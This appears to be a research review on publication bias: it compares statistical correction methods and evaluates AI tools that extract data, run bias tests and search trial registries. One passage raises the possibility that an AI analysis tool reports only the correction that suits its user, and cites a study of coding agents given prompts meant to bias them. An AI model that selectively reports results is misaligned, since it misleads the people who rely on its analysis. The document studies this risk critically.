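| Han and colleagues | Yes or no | A wrong answer, or too much certainty in one | Confidence often fails to fall when evidence conflicts |
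| Polzak and colleagues | One of five options | Any difference from the Cochrane review | Answers too definite |
| Liu and colleagues | Three-paragraph report | Claims that some sources contradict | Answers too definite |
| Zhang and colleagues | Short written answer | Failing to reach the reviewers' conclusion | Too much hedging |
| Igoe and colleagues | Probability | Distance from the actual outcome | Forecasts too low, reactions too strong |

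The choice of questions matters as much as the format. In MedEvidence, "uncertain" is sometimes the right answer, so a model can lose points by being too definite. Zhang and colleagues removed conflicts without a clear winner, so hedging could only lower a model's score on the conflicts that remained. A model that hedged on every conflict would get the uncertain questions in MedEvidence right but fail every conflict question in Zhang and colleagues' test.

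The two findings may also share a cause. If a model can't tell which study deserves more weight, it must still pick one when the format requires a choice, but can list both otherwise. Fuller instructions helped little in either test. Asking models to grade the evidence did not remove the weakness in MedEvidence, and telling them about the conflict raised agreement with Zhang and colleagues' reviewers by only about 1 percentage point. However, the tests used different models and topics, so researchers would need to give the same models the same conflicts in both formats to check this explanation.

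### Is hedging an error when studies may be missing?

There is a good case for weighing conflicting studies rather than just calling the evidence mixed. Doctors have to treat patients whatever the state of the evidence, and a randomized trial is still better evidence than a preliminary study even if other studies are missing. Publication bias also tends to push estimates in a known direction. If most of the missing studies are null, a summary should lower the estimate, and calling the evidence mixed doesn't do that. Constant hedging also hides differences between literatures. It would treat the 12 older antidepressants, with 23 unpublished trials, the same as the two newest drugs in the later analysis, which had none.

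The answer keys used to test models also come from published studies, where a conclusion may look clearly better supported because of publication bias. Suppose a reader thinks a treatment has a 20% chance of working, then finds five papers with statistically significant results in a field where such results are 100 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. The odds that the treatment works rise about fourfold, from 1:4 to roughly even. A model that declined to take a side would be right, but it would lose points on any test that treated the published conclusion as true.

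Whether hedging is justified depends on what the model is hedging about. When the unpublished trials of the older antidepressants and the FDA's versions of the published ones were included, the estimated effect fell from 0.41 to 0.31 but remained positive. Doubt about the size of the benefit was justified, but refusing to say whether the drugs worked on average would have been too cautious. Refusing to take a side is easier to defend when the claimed effect is small and the field publishes almost no null results. In the running example, a good summary would say that the treatment probably helps, but by less than the published average of 0.32. "Results are mixed" would be less useful and also misleading, because the differences between the studies come mainly from chance and selective publication.

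## Statistical methods for correcting publication bias

A reviewer who wants to know how far below 0.32 the true effect in the example lies has to estimate what the unpublished studies found. Statisticians have developed more than a dozen methods for doing this from the published results alone. The methods rely on different signs that studies are missing, so they often produce different estimates for the same literature.

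### How a meta-analysis pools results

A standard meta-analysis gives each study's estimate, y, a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error, se:

pooled estimate = Σ(y ÷ se²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ se²)

Statisticians call this inverse-variance pooling. A study with a standard error of 0.05 gets 16 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.20. In the example, all 34 published studies have the same standard error, so the pooled estimate is their ordinary average, 0.32.

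The formula assumes that all the studies measure one true effect, but true effects vary with the dose, the participants and the setting. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by adding the variance of the true effects, τ², to each study's squared standard error before calculating the weights. This makes the weights more equal, which gives more influence to small studies, whose estimates publication bias inflates the most. For example, if a large study (standard error 0.05) estimates an effect of 0.20 and a small one (standard error 0.20) estimates 0.50, the simple formula gives a combined estimate of 0.22. A random-effects analysis with a τ of 0.20 gives 0.30.

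### Weighting studies by their chance of publication

Correction would be easy if reviewers knew the publication rate. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, explain why. If significant results are five times as likely to be published as others, each non-significant study in print stands for five that researchers ran, so it should count five times. In the example:

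(17 × 0.50 + 5 × 16.6 × 0.14) ÷ (17 + 5 × 16.6) = 0.20

This recovers the true effect, but only because the example states the publication rate. The table shows the result of other guesses.

| Assumed advantage of significant results | Corrected estimate | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 5 times (correct) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 times | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.5 |

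In the bottom row, the reviewer discards every significant result and averages the rest. Lewis and colleagues use this as a worst case. If the average is still clearly above zero, no filter of this kind can account for the whole effect. The method is deliberately harsh, and would still return 0.14 if applied to all 100 studies with none missing.

The method also assumes that the published non-significant studies are representative of all non-significant studies. If researchers publish results that just miss significance and leave the rest unpublished, even the published non-significant estimates will be too high, and no multiplier will reliably recover 0.20.

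*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) uses 81 simulated scenarios to test weights based on a study's chance of publication. The weights largely removed the tendency to overestimate the effect in a later replication. Under strong publication bias, the uncorrected models' 95% prediction intervals contained the replication result less than 85% of the time, while the corrected models' intervals stayed closer to 95%.

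### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Reviewers rarely know the publication rate, so they often look for signs of bias in the published results. A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise studies cluster at the top and imprecise ones scatter widely at the bottom, so a complete literature should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies are published only when their estimates are high, the lower left of the funnel will be empty.

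Egger's test turns this into a calculation. It fits a line through the studies, giving precise ones more weight:

estimate = a + b × se

If b differs significantly from zero, estimates change systematically as studies become less precise. Researchers call this a small-study effect. Publication bias can cause one, but so can other differences between small and large studies. The test has little power with few studies, so guidelines usually recommend at least ten.

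Neither method works in the example. All 34 published studies have the same precision, so the funnel plot is a flat row of points and the test cannot estimate a slope, even though 66 of the 100 studies are missing.

### Trim-and-fill

Duval and Tweedie's trim-and-fill method, from 2000, estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel and adds substitutes for them. It ranks the n studies by their distance from the pooled estimate, then adds up the ranks of those above it to get T. One common version of the formula is:

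missing studies = (4T − n(n + 1)) ÷ (2n − 1)

In a symmetrical set, T averages n(n + 1) ÷ 4, so the formula gives about zero. If the highest estimates lie further from the centre than the lowest, T rises, and so does the formula's result. The method then removes that many of the highest estimates, recalculates the centre and repeats until the number stops changing. Finally, it restores the removed studies, adds a mirror image of each one on the other side, and pools everything.

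Trim-and-fill assumes that the missing studies are the ones with the lowest estimates. But in the example, the filter removes four-fifths of all results below 0.39, including many close to the true effect. Trim-and-fill would add only about four of the 66 missing studies and lower the estimate to roughly 0.28.

### PET-PEESE

PET-PEESE extends Egger's line to a hypothetical study so large that its standard error is zero. Publication bias should barely affect such a study, so the height of the line at that point serves as the corrected estimate. The method combines two regressions, both of which give precise studies more weight:

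PET: estimate = a + b × se

PEESE: estimate = a + b × se²

PET suits a treatment with no effect. If only significant benefits are published, the average published estimate is then about 2.34 times the standard error, so plotting estimates against standard errors gives a straight line through zero. When the treatment has a real effect, PEESE is more suitable. Nearly all precise studies of a real effect are significant, so their published estimates are hardly biased and the plotted line flattens as the standard error shrinks. The analyst runs PET first. If the corrected PET estimate differs significantly from zero, usually at the 10% level, the analyst reports the PEESE estimate, and otherwise the PET estimate.

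The method needs studies of different sizes, so it can't correct the original example. Suppose half of the 100 teams had instead run larger studies with a standard error of 0.05. The published results of those studies would average 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the smaller ones. PET would give 0.16, which is too low, and PEESE would give 0.19.

The rule for choosing between PET and PEESE can go wrong. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) applies PET-PEESE to nine experiments from 2011 that claimed to show that people can sense future events. PET gave an effect of −0.18, significantly below zero, which would mean that people sense the future worse than chance. Because this implausible result was significant, the rule selected PEESE, which gave a sensible estimate of 0.02.

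PET-PEESE estimates also vary widely from one set of studies to the next. According to Bartoš and colleagues, the method is least reliable when there are ten or fewer studies, when true effects differ greatly between studies, or when every study has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect.

### Selection models

A selection model describes two processes at once: how studies produce estimates, and how the chance of publication depends on the result. Vevea and Hedges published an influential version in 1995. Before publication, the estimates follow a bell curve, f(y), with mean μ and variance se² + τ². A weight function, w(y), gives the relative chance that each result is published. The probability density of a published estimate is then:

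density = w(y) × f(y) ÷ ∫ w(t) × f(t) dt

In the simplest version, w is 1 for significant results and an unknown constant, ω, for the rest. This version is called the three-parameter selection model because it has three unknowns: μ, τ and ω. Software finds the values that make the published results most likely. Other versions add thresholds, for example to separate results just short of significance from results in the wrong direction.

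This approach works on the example even though all the studies have the same precision. The published non-significant studies average 0.14 and the significant ones average 0.50. A bell curve centred on 0.20 would produce those same averages below and above the threshold. That curve would put 83% of the studies below the threshold, but only half of the published ones are there. The model's estimate is therefore that non-significant results were about a fifth as likely to be published as significant ones.

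The corrected estimate is 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.31. This interval is wider than the uncorrected one, 0.25 to 0.39, because the model estimates the publication rate as well as the effect.

The answer depends on the assumed shapes of both curves. A selection model treats two results in the same significance category as equally publishable, however large their effects are. It also needs some non-significant results, because without them the data provide very little information about how many are missing. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) reports a warning by McShane and colleagues that these models should be used to show how results change under different assumptions about publication, not to supply a single corrected number.

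Andrews and Kasy (2019) relaxed some of these assumptions. They showed that, with enough studies, analysts can estimate the relative chance of publication at each level of significance without fixing the shape of the weight function in advance. Their method assumes that true effects are unrelated to study precision. Imprecise studies should then produce the same results as precise ones with extra random noise, so any other difference between them points to selection. Analysts still use simple step functions in practice, and the more flexible versions often fail to produce an estimate from the small number of studies in most meta-analyses.

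### P-curve and z-curve

P-curve uses only significant results, so it doesn't need to know how many null results are missing. If there is no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If the effect is real, they pile up near zero. To estimate the size of the effect, the method tries different values of μ and calculates, for each study, how surprising its result would be among significant results only:

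probability = P(estimate ≥ y, given μ) ÷ P(estimate is significant, given μ)

At the correct value of μ, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, the 17 significant results give an estimated effect of about 0.20, but discarding the other published studies makes the estimate less precise. Even the best possible estimate from those 17 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.41.

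Differences between studies cause a larger problem. Suppose half of the 100 teams tested a version of the treatment that does nothing and half tested one with an effect of 0.40. The average effect is still 0.20, but about 95% of the significant results would come from the version that works, so p-curve would return an estimate close to 0.40. That may be a fair estimate for the studies with significant results, but it's a poor estimate of the treatment's average effect.

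Z-curve allows for such differences by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the significant results, each expressed as its estimate divided by its standard error. It doesn't produce an effect size. Replication Index, a blog by one of the method's developers, describes its two main results. The expected replication rate is the average chance that a significant study would be significant again if repeated with a new sample of the same size. The expected discovery rate is the estimated share of all studies, published or not, that have significant results.

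Both rates are 17% in the example, while half of the published studies are significant, and that gap is a sign of publication bias. The discovery rate also limits how many of the significant results could be false positives:

maximum share = (1 ÷ 0.17 − 1) × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 26%

The actual share in the example is zero because every study tested a real effect. With only 17 significant results, z-curve's estimates would also be very imprecise.

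### Averaging over several models

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) was designed for cases where the analyst doesn't know which correction fits. Bartoš and colleagues' version fits 36 models, one for each combination of an effect or no effect, differences between studies or no differences, and nine assumptions about publication bias (no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE).

Each model starts with a prior probability, and all the models without publication bias share half of the total. RoBMA then raises the probability of models that predicted the data well and lowers the rest. The corrected estimate is a weighted average:

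corrected estimate = Σ(probability of model given the data × model's estimate)

For the nine experiments on sensing the future, the combined probability of the PET and PEESE models rose from 25% to 67%. The selection models stayed at about 27%, and the models without publication bias fell from 50% to 6%. The table shows the estimates from different sets of models. The Bayes factor measures how much better the models with an effect predicted the data than the models without one, so a value above 1 favours an effect.

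| Corrections included | Estimated effect | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two selection models that ignore the direction of the result | 0.149 | 98 |
| Those two, plus four that favour positive results | 0.097 | 1.9 |
| PET and PEESE only | 0.013 | 0.23 |
| All eight | 0.038 | 0.48 |

The first row would count as strong evidence that people can sense the future. The original method wrongly assumed that significant results in these experiments were equally publishable in either direction. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) finds that with all eight corrections included, the evidence largely disappears across a range of assumptions about how big the effect might be. Averaging therefore protects against choosing the wrong model only if the set includes one that is roughly right.

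### Performance in simulations

Simulations are useful for comparing correction methods because the researcher sets the true effect. In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) simulated meta-analyses typical of psychology, varying the true effect, the number of studies, and the amount of publication bias and p-hacking. No method performed best under all conditions. Their online tool, *Meta-Showdown Explorer*, shows how each method performed under the conditions a user considers plausible.

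Bartoš and colleagues tested 13 methods under 1,620 simulated conditions, using Carter and colleagues' settings and three other sets of simulations. On Carter and colleagues' settings, PET-PEESE had the lowest average bias, 0.06, compared with 0.15 for a random-effects analysis. But it ranked fifth on mean squared error, which also penalizes estimates that vary widely. The 36-model version of RoBMA ranked ninth on mean squared error in those settings because it overcorrected when p-hacking was strong, but it ranked first in the other three sets.

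The methods were worse at deciding whether an effect existed. When the true effect was zero, a random-effects analysis found a significant effect 65% of the time. The rate was 29% for PET-PEESE, 26% for the three-parameter selection model and 9% for RoBMA. Part of RoBMA's advantage may come from its stricter threshold, a Bayes factor of 10, whereas most of the others needed only a p-value below 0.05.

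Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, argue that people who invent a method tend to test it on simulations that suit it. They built a public benchmark from the same four sets of simulations, and anyone can add a method to it. For almost every method except RoBMA, a significant corrected effect was weak evidence that an effect existed, because the methods were almost as likely to produce a significant result when there was no effect. A non-significant corrected effect was more informative. Among the uncorrected methods, simple inverse-variance pooling had less error and bias on average than random effects, since it gives small studies less weight.

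The benchmark also ranks the methods differently from the 2022 comparison. In its *Complete Results*, WAAP-WLS has the best average rank for typical error (7.4), and RoBMA is sixth (8.6). WAAP-WLS is a simple method that averages only the adequately powered studies if there are enough of them, and otherwise pools all the studies. Average ranks are a limited guide, though, because they don't show how badly a method can fail. An Andrews and Kasy model ranks second in the benchmark, but in one set of simulations in the 2022 comparison, some extreme estimates gave it the largest error of all 13 methods.

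### Comparison with large replications

Simulated data usually satisfy the assumptions of at least some correction methods, but real literatures may not. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) compares meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with large replications of the same effects across many laboratories. The replication teams had fixed their plans in advance, and their results were published regardless of the outcome. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications.

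Bartoš, Maier and colleagues later applied 13 methods to the same 15 pairs. The table shows seven of these methods. The last column is the root mean square error, which measures how far a method's estimates typically were from the replication results.

| Method | Average estimate ÷ average replication | Average difference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, uncorrected | 2.59 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
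| WAAP-WLS | 2.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| P-curve | 2.37 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.32 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 2.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| RoBMA, 36 models | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

If the replications show the true effects, dividing each method's average difference from the replications by the uncorrected difference of 0.26 gives roughly the share of bias left after correction. That share is about 0.1 for RoBMA, 0.2 for PET-PEESE and 0.75 for the selection model. WAAP-WLS, which ranks first in the simulation benchmark, removed almost none of the bias.

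PET-PEESE removed about 80% of the average difference but only 17% of the typical error. The average improved more because estimates that were too low cancelled out estimates that were too high, which doesn't help a reviewer correcting a single meta-analysis.

RoBMA was better on both measures, but at a Bayes factor threshold of 10, its results were inconclusive about whether an effect existed in 12 of the 15 cases. That may accurately reflect weak evidence, but it doesn't help someone who needs a yes or no. The test was also small, and RoBMA's developers ran it.

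Researchers disagree about how to interpret the comparison, and the table is consistent with both views. Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections they tested could not fully remove the inflation. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* cites the same results in favour of corrections, because the corrected estimates were closer to the replications.

Lewis and colleagues object that the replications may not measure the same effects as the meta-analyses. They applied their worst-case correction, which discards every significant positive result, to 13 of the pairs. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in eight of the 13 pairs the corrected effect was still larger than the effect in the replication. If publication depended only on significance, no amount of publication bias could explain those remaining gaps.

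One of the effects comes from experiments in which people imagine a friendly meeting with a member of another group. The original study tested British non-Muslim students, with British Muslims as the other group. The replication covered nine countries, and 34 of its 35 sites kept Muslims as the other group, although prejudice against Muslims probably varied across sites. A smaller effect in the replication could therefore be accurate without showing that the original effect was inflated.

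A correction that exactly matched the replications might therefore overcorrect. The objection is limited, though, because the worst case doesn't account for researchers shelving the least promising null results. Publication bias probably explains some of the gap between the meta-analyses and the replications, but the 15 pairs can't show how much.

### How p-hacking disrupts corrections

Most corrections treat published estimates as unmanipulated results from an incomplete set, but p-hacking changes the estimates themselves. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) distinguish fast p-hacking, which changes p-values a lot, from slow p-hacking, which changes them slightly. They show that fast p-hacking always increases the bias in the published average. Slow p-hacking increases it when the publication filter is weak but reduces it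 when the filter is strong.

The second result is surprising, but the running example shows how it can happen. About 14 of the 100 teams get an estimate between 0.30 and 0.39, just short of significance. Suppose they all push it up to 0.40. If one in five non-significant studies is published, the published average rises from 0.32 to 0.34. If none is published, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.45, because the altered estimates are lower than the lucky ones that would otherwise be the only ones published. Cai and colleagues find suggestive evidence of both patterns in research on behavioural nudges and development aid.

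P-hacking can produce a cluster of results just past the significance threshold. A very small effect and a strict filter would produce the same cluster, so a method that ignores p-hacking may lower its estimate too much. Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) reports that p-hacking lowered the estimates of every method it simulated by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In the running example, an error of that size would roughly halve or erase a true effect of 0.20. Newer methods model p-hacking directly, and *Benchmark for Publication Bias Correction Methods*, the software behind the shared simulations, now includes some of them.

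### When small studies differ for other reasons

Egger's test, trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE treat a difference between small and large studies as a sign of bias. But small trials may enrol sicker patients or deliver a treatment more carefully. Researchers who expect a large effect may also plan a smaller study, since they need fewer participants to detect it. In either case, PET-PEESE would remove a real difference along with any bias.

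*What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* points out that the standard error of a correlation depends on the correlation itself. With 100 participants, it is about 0.099 for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.064 for a correlation of 0.6, so larger effects look more precise. This can create, distort or hide the pattern that these tests look for, even if no study is missing. Converting the correlations to the Fisher's z scale avoids the problem.

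*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) shows how hard these signs are to read. It pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Its search ended in May 2025, so it covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

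Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues took the second result to suggest a low risk of publication bias. That interpretation is too reassuring, because trim-and-fill adds studies only when the most extreme results lie mainly on one side, while Egger's test can detect a gradual change in results with study size. A funnel plot can show this gradual change without a clear gap on one side. The analysis also had only 12 results, which is little data for either method.

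The significant test isn't good evidence of publication bias either. About 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. Study size also varied with what the studies tested. The two smallest comparisons, with 300 participants each, were live debates with GPT-4. The three largest, with about 3,900 to 4,500 each, tested political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or propaganda written by GPT-3. A link between study size and effect could mean that some models and formats persuade better than others.

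It's also unclear which results would go unpublished. Findings that AI beats people, falls short of them, or even does equally well are all newsworthy. Most corrections assume that publication favours results in one direction, or significant results in general, and both assumptions may be wrong here.

The team did, however, have to exclude four published papers because they lacked the necessary statistics and their authors didn't supply enough information. Trim-and-fill did not detect these omissions, since it can detect missing results only if their absence makes the funnel plot asymmetric.

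### Choosing between conflicting corrections

Studies of children's learning during the COVID-19 pandemic find an average loss of 0.14 standard deviations before correction for publication bias. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), the three-parameter selection model changes this estimate much less than PEESE does. No one can tell which corrected estimate is right without a complete list of the studies, which doesn't exist.

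The choice of correction method can change conclusions about a whole discipline. One study chose a correction for each psychology meta-analysis according to how much the results in it varied. It found little overestimation, and some of its corrections even increased the estimated effects. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* responds to that study using robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which often made larger corrections and found notable bias.

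Carter and colleagues recommend that analysts report several corrections and discuss which conditions are most plausible. This makes it harder for analysts to pick the method that gives the answer they want, but it can leave readers with conflicting estimates. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) objects that articles using this approach often reach no clear conclusion, and argues for checking each method's assumptions first. Its example is ego depletion, the idea that using willpower leaves less of it for the next task. The uncorrected average was about 0.6 standard deviations, while a corrected analysis and credible replications suggest an effect below 0.1. Giving every method equal weight in that case would have meant still considering estimates that the evidence had already undermined.

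Checking assumptions can rule out some methods. PET-PEESE is a poor choice when all the studies are about the same size, and p-curve when their true effects differ widely. But reviewers can't observe how much p-hacking took place or why small studies got larger effects, so several methods will often remain. RoBMA is then a reasonable default because of how its estimates compared with the replications, unless p-hacking looks severe. The basic version treats results as independent, although many studies report several related ones. *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* extends RoBMA to these studies.

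For the 34 published studies in the example, a careful reviewer who didn't know the publication rate could report the selection model's estimate of 0.20, its interval of 0.09 to 0.31, and the worst case of 0.14. The reviewer would need every study's estimate and standard error to calculate these figures, and a summary written from abstracts may have neither.

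## Using AI to apply corrections and recover unpublished results

An AI tool could make a summary less biased than the published literature by applying a statistical correction or by finding results that were never published in a journal. Recovered results supply some of the missing data, which a correction can only estimate.

### Spotting bias in a funnel plot

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI for Meta-Analysis*, tested whether AI models could detect publication bias in a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. They simulated meta-analyses of 15 to 75 studies with a true effect of zero. In three-quarters of these meta-analyses, they removed the studies with the least favourable results, up to a quarter of the original studies. They then showed the plots to GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 Vision, explained what asymmetry looks like, and asked whether bias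 was present.

GPT-4o detected 40% of the biased sets and correctly identified 64% of the unbiased ones. Llama's figures were 53% and 48%. Also giving the models each study's estimate and standard error barely helped. When GPT-4o reported bias, it was right 77% of the time, but it would have been right 75% of the time by always answering "bias".

The researchers ran each prompt five times and counted an answer as correct only if all five runs agreed. If the runs were independent, a model that was right on 83% of runs would get all five right only about 40% of the time. Runs on the same plot are not independent, so GPT-4o's detection rate on a single run could be anywhere from 40% to 83%.

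The simulation itself is a bigger problem. In some of the biased sets, the researchers removed the studies with the highest two-sided p-values. When the true effect is zero, those studies have estimates close to zero, with about as many positive as negative. Removing them can leave a funnel that is hollow but symmetrical, with an average still near zero. A model told to look for asymmetry could reasonably report none. The researchers also mention removing negative results, which would make a plot lopsided, so it is unclear how many plots have this problem.

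Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have long superseded them. A current model might read the plots better, but software can run the tests directly on the numbers. Xing and colleagues cite research in which human readers of funnel plots did no better than chance. They also cite surveys in which fewer than 15% of recent healthcare meta-analyses ran a formal test for publication bias, and more than half applied asymmetry tests in unsuitable conditions. A tool that always ran the right tests would improve on current practice.

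### Agents that run the tests in code

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models search for studies and extract results, while ordinary code pools them and runs Egger's test and trim-and-fill. The researchers tested it on whether AI is more persuasive than people, the question in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis. The system pooled 20 results from eight studies in half an hour, for about $1.50. Egger's test was significant (p = 0.006), as it had been in the human meta-analysis.

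However, the system's pooled effect was 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.23), while the human review had found 0.02 and no significant difference. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two conclusions broadly similar because the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance borrowed from projects that re-run published analyses. That tolerance is too generous here, because in the running example it would accept any estimate from zero to twice the true effect. The researchers trace the gap mainly to which studies the system found and included. One of the eight studies should have been excluded because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them, and a bias test can't correct for including the wrong study.

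In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a much larger system that updates itself as new papers appear. GPT-6 Astra extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers comparing people working with generative AI to people working alone. On average, working with AI improved performance by 0.53 standard deviations. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, and Egger's test was highly significant, but trim-and-fill added no studies, so the adjusted estimate is also 0.53. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that trim-and-fill isn't conclusive. They report no selection model, PET-PEESE or RoBMA estimate, so the 0.53 estimate is effectively uncorrected.

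The search design may add to the bias. The system excludes preprints, working papers and theses, and it finds some studies through the reference lists of papers it has already included. Reference lists tend to favour significant results, at least in biomedicine. The system also looks for newer papers that cite the included ones, and this search doesn't depend on how often the newer papers have been cited.

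### Extracting effect sizes and standard errors

Every correction needs each study's estimate and standard error, and older AI models often got these wrong. *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence* (Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues, 2025) compared 312,329 data points that eight models extracted from 2,179 psychology studies with the data that human reviewers had extracted. The models' accuracy was excellent for 12% of the 186 variables, high for 8%, acceptable for 15% and unacceptable by every measure for 20%. For the rest, the measures disagreed. The models extracted descriptions of a study's context more accurately than the numbers used to calculate effect sizes.

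In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary on that study, Macnamara notes that the eight models together took less than an hour to do work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours, and that the accuracy figures depend on the human reviewers having been right. Her most relevant warning for publication bias is that a model given only the article can give the impression of having considered everything, while a careful reviewer also checks the supplement, the preregistration and any earlier version in a dissertation. Evidence of selective reporting is found mainly in those other documents.

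Models can also leave results out. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found that three models extracting data from randomized trials were usually accurate but missed a lot. Customized prompts increased the share of the data they found by up to 15%. Omissions would add to publication bias if models missed null outcomes more often than significant ones, which is plausible when a paper reports the null ones only in a line of a table.

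Newer models seem much better. In AutoAnalysis, Claude Fable 5.1 checked the numbers that GPT-6 Astra had extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. With only 30 papers checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10% of papers, and two models can misread a table in the same way. AutoSynthesis, which used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, did worse. Its effect sizes had a correlation of only 0.69 with those in the human review, based on the seven that could be compared.

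A small shortcut in data extraction can ruin a correction. Suppose a tool reads only abstracts, and each of the 17 significant studies in the example gives its estimate and "p < 0.05". To get a standard error, the tool treats the p-value as exactly 0.05 and divides the estimate by 1.96. A study with an estimate of 0.40 gets a standard error of 0.20, which is correct, but one with an estimate of 0.70 gets 0.36. Larger effects now look less precise, although all 17 studies were equally precise. The points lie on a straight line through zero, so PET, which extends that line to a standard error of zero, would estimate that the treatment has no effect.

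### Choosing a correction and reporting the alternatives

An agent with the right numbers still has to choose a correction method. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* shows how much the choice can matter by applying several corrections to the same 291 estimates from 42 studies. The table also expresses each result as a share of what students normally learn in a school year, about 0.40 standard deviations.

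| Method | Estimated effect on learning | Share of a school year |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.140 | 35% lost |
| PEESE | −0.245 | 61% lost |
| Three-parameter selection model | −0.123 | 31% lost |
| RoBMA | −0.118 | 30% lost |
| Worst case, discarding every significant loss | 0.021 | 5% gained |

An education ministry relying on a tool that reported only the PEESE estimate would see a loss twice as large as the RoBMA estimate. The researchers distrust PEESE here because converting test scores to standard deviations can make the estimates correlate with their standard errors even if no study is missing. They prefer RoBMA and another method designed for that problem, which both give about −0.12. An agent would need to know how researchers had measured the outcome to make the same choice, and the regression output doesn't include that information.

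Software can run all of these methods in minutes, so a tool could easily report the whole table, but it could also report only the result that suits the user. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) gives some idea of how many results a tool could choose from. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analysed the same social science dataset 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt meant to bias them. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted an average of 55 statistical models per run and Codex 18.

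The biased prompt made no statistically clear difference, which is mildly reassuring, but 20 runs can only reveal large effects. Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 5 in 20, which could be chance or a real shift. A reviewer can limit the problem by deciding which corrections to apply before the agent sees any results. Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their main analyses for AutoAnalysis in this way.

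### An agent's audit of 311,751 meta-analyses

Chen, She and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking bias in the evidence ecosystem*, applied an agent to the records of 311,751 published meta-analyses. They estimate that more than a quarter may have too little data to detect an effect reliably. They also found that reported p-values cluster near 0.05, which could mean that reviewers tended to report results that just reached significance. But the researchers say that rounding, the choice of statistical model and extraction errors could produce the same cluster. Recording "p < 0.05" as 0.05, as in the example above, is one such extraction error.

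The checks on the output were limited. The team compared the accuracy and stability of ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and combined the best performers. They report high accuracy but acknowledge a "validation gap" and call for reference data prepared by experts. The estimate of a quarter is also uncertain because the agent read only abstracts, which often lack the variances needed to calculate statistical power.

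Even accurate figures would not show how much publication bias there is in these meta-analyses. To correct a meta-analysis, the agent would need the estimate and standard error of every study in it, and abstracts normally report only the pooled result. Chen and colleagues recommend using the system to flag meta-analyses for people to examine. That seems right, though flagging p-values near 0.05 would also pick out many honestly obtained results.

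### Matching registered trials to publications

According to *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025), the US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, contains 543,172 study records, of which 60,449 are for completed studies with posted results. Many of the other studies are still running, so they can't all be counted as hidden findings. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (Zhao, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes agents that build a meta-analysis from registry records, so a trial with posted results can be included whether or not a journal published it.

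*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) tests how much a registry search can add to a published review. The review, a 2021 network meta-analysis, compared several treatments at once and included 29 trials. AI agents screened 1,784 registry records. They agreed that 14 were eligible and 1,670 were not, but disagreed on the other 100. Two human reviewers checked those 100 and found 24 more eligible trials. In total, the search found 17 eligible trials that the original review had not included.

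Some of the 17 may have finished after 2021, so they may not all be cases of publication bias. The result also depended heavily on the human reviewers. A fully automatic system that discarded the disputed records would have found only 14 of the 38 eligible trials.

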